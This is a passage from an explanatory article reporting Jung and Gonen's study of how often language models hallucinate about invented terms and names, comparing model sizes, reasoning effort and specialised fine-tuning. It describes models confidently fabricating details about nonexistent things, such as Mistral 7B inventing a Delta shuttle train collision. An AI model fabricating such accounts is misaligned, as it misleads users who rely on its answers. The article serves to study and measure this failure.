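| Qwen 3 14B | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 10% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 21% |
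| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 22% | 20% |

In the Qwen 3 family, hallucination fell steadily as models grew to 14 billion parameters, but the largest model did about as badly on invented names as the smallest. The larger Llama also did worse than the smaller one, though it comes from a later release and so differs in more than size. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash. Larger models may find more plausible connections between the parts of an invented name, which could lead them to treat it as familiar, but Jung and Gonen didn't test this.

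A low hallucination rate doesn't always mean that a model is good at distinguishing invented concepts from real ones. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, which abstained most often on invented concepts, also abstained more on well-known ones. Jung and Gonen also checked 64 abstentions by hand and found false claims in 11. Mistral 7B, for example, said that the invented "Delta Air train crash" was not widely known, then described a fictitious collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport.

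The wording of the question made a large difference. At low effort, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B wrongly accepted only 4% of the invented terms when asked whether they existed, but 73% when asked for a place associated with them. It could recognise nearly all of the terms as fake, yet it usually answered questions that assumed they were real. More pre-training wouldn't fix that, but post-training could teach the model to check whether a term exists before answering any question about it.

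This model seemed to hallucinate less when it thought more. Raising its effort from low to medium cut its average hallucination rate from 47% to 29% on terms and from 51% to 42% on names. But at medium effort it sometimes reached its length limit before answering. Jung and Gonen excluded those attempts, so some of the improvement may come from dropping the hardest cases.

### More training on the same model

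Comparisons between Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 can't hold pre-training fixed. Jung and Gonen come closer by comparing three specialised models with the general models they were built from. The models in each pair have the same size and original pre-training.

| General model | Specialised model | Subject of the invented terms | Hallucination rate, general | Hallucination rate, specialised |
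|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Medicine | 90% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | BioMistral 7B | Medicine | 67% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | SaulLM 7B | Law | 64% | 90% |

Further training cut hallucination nearly in half in one case and made it much worse in another. The two failures fit the finding that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can teach a model to answer when it should abstain. A model trained on a lot of legal text may also be better at inventing a convincing definition for a fake legal term. MedGemma shows that specialised training doesn't have to increase hallucination, though it may also have become more likely to avoid discussing real medical terms.

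These comparisons are still imperfect tests of post-training, because developers of specialised models often do mid-training or continued pre-training first, training them to predict text in documents from the field before fine-tuning them on example answers. The comparisons do show that a model's tendency to guess can change by 40 points or more without any change in size.

### What the comparisons can't rule out

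Several other differences between released models could affect these results:

- *Undisclosed training.* Developers seldom disclose everything they changed, and the changes usually span several stages. For Astra's alignment, they ranged from the mix of pre-training data to the grading used in reinforcement learning.
- *Search.* Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots often recognised an invented concept after a search found nothing. But a rare term may return a few poor matches, and some organisations can't allow searches for reasons of privacy or security.
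- *Effort.* Astra's gains over Sol were largest at low settings, so a comparison made only at maximum effort would have understated them.
- *Instructions.* AA-Omniscience tells models to abstain when they don't know, and some models may be less cautious without that prompt.
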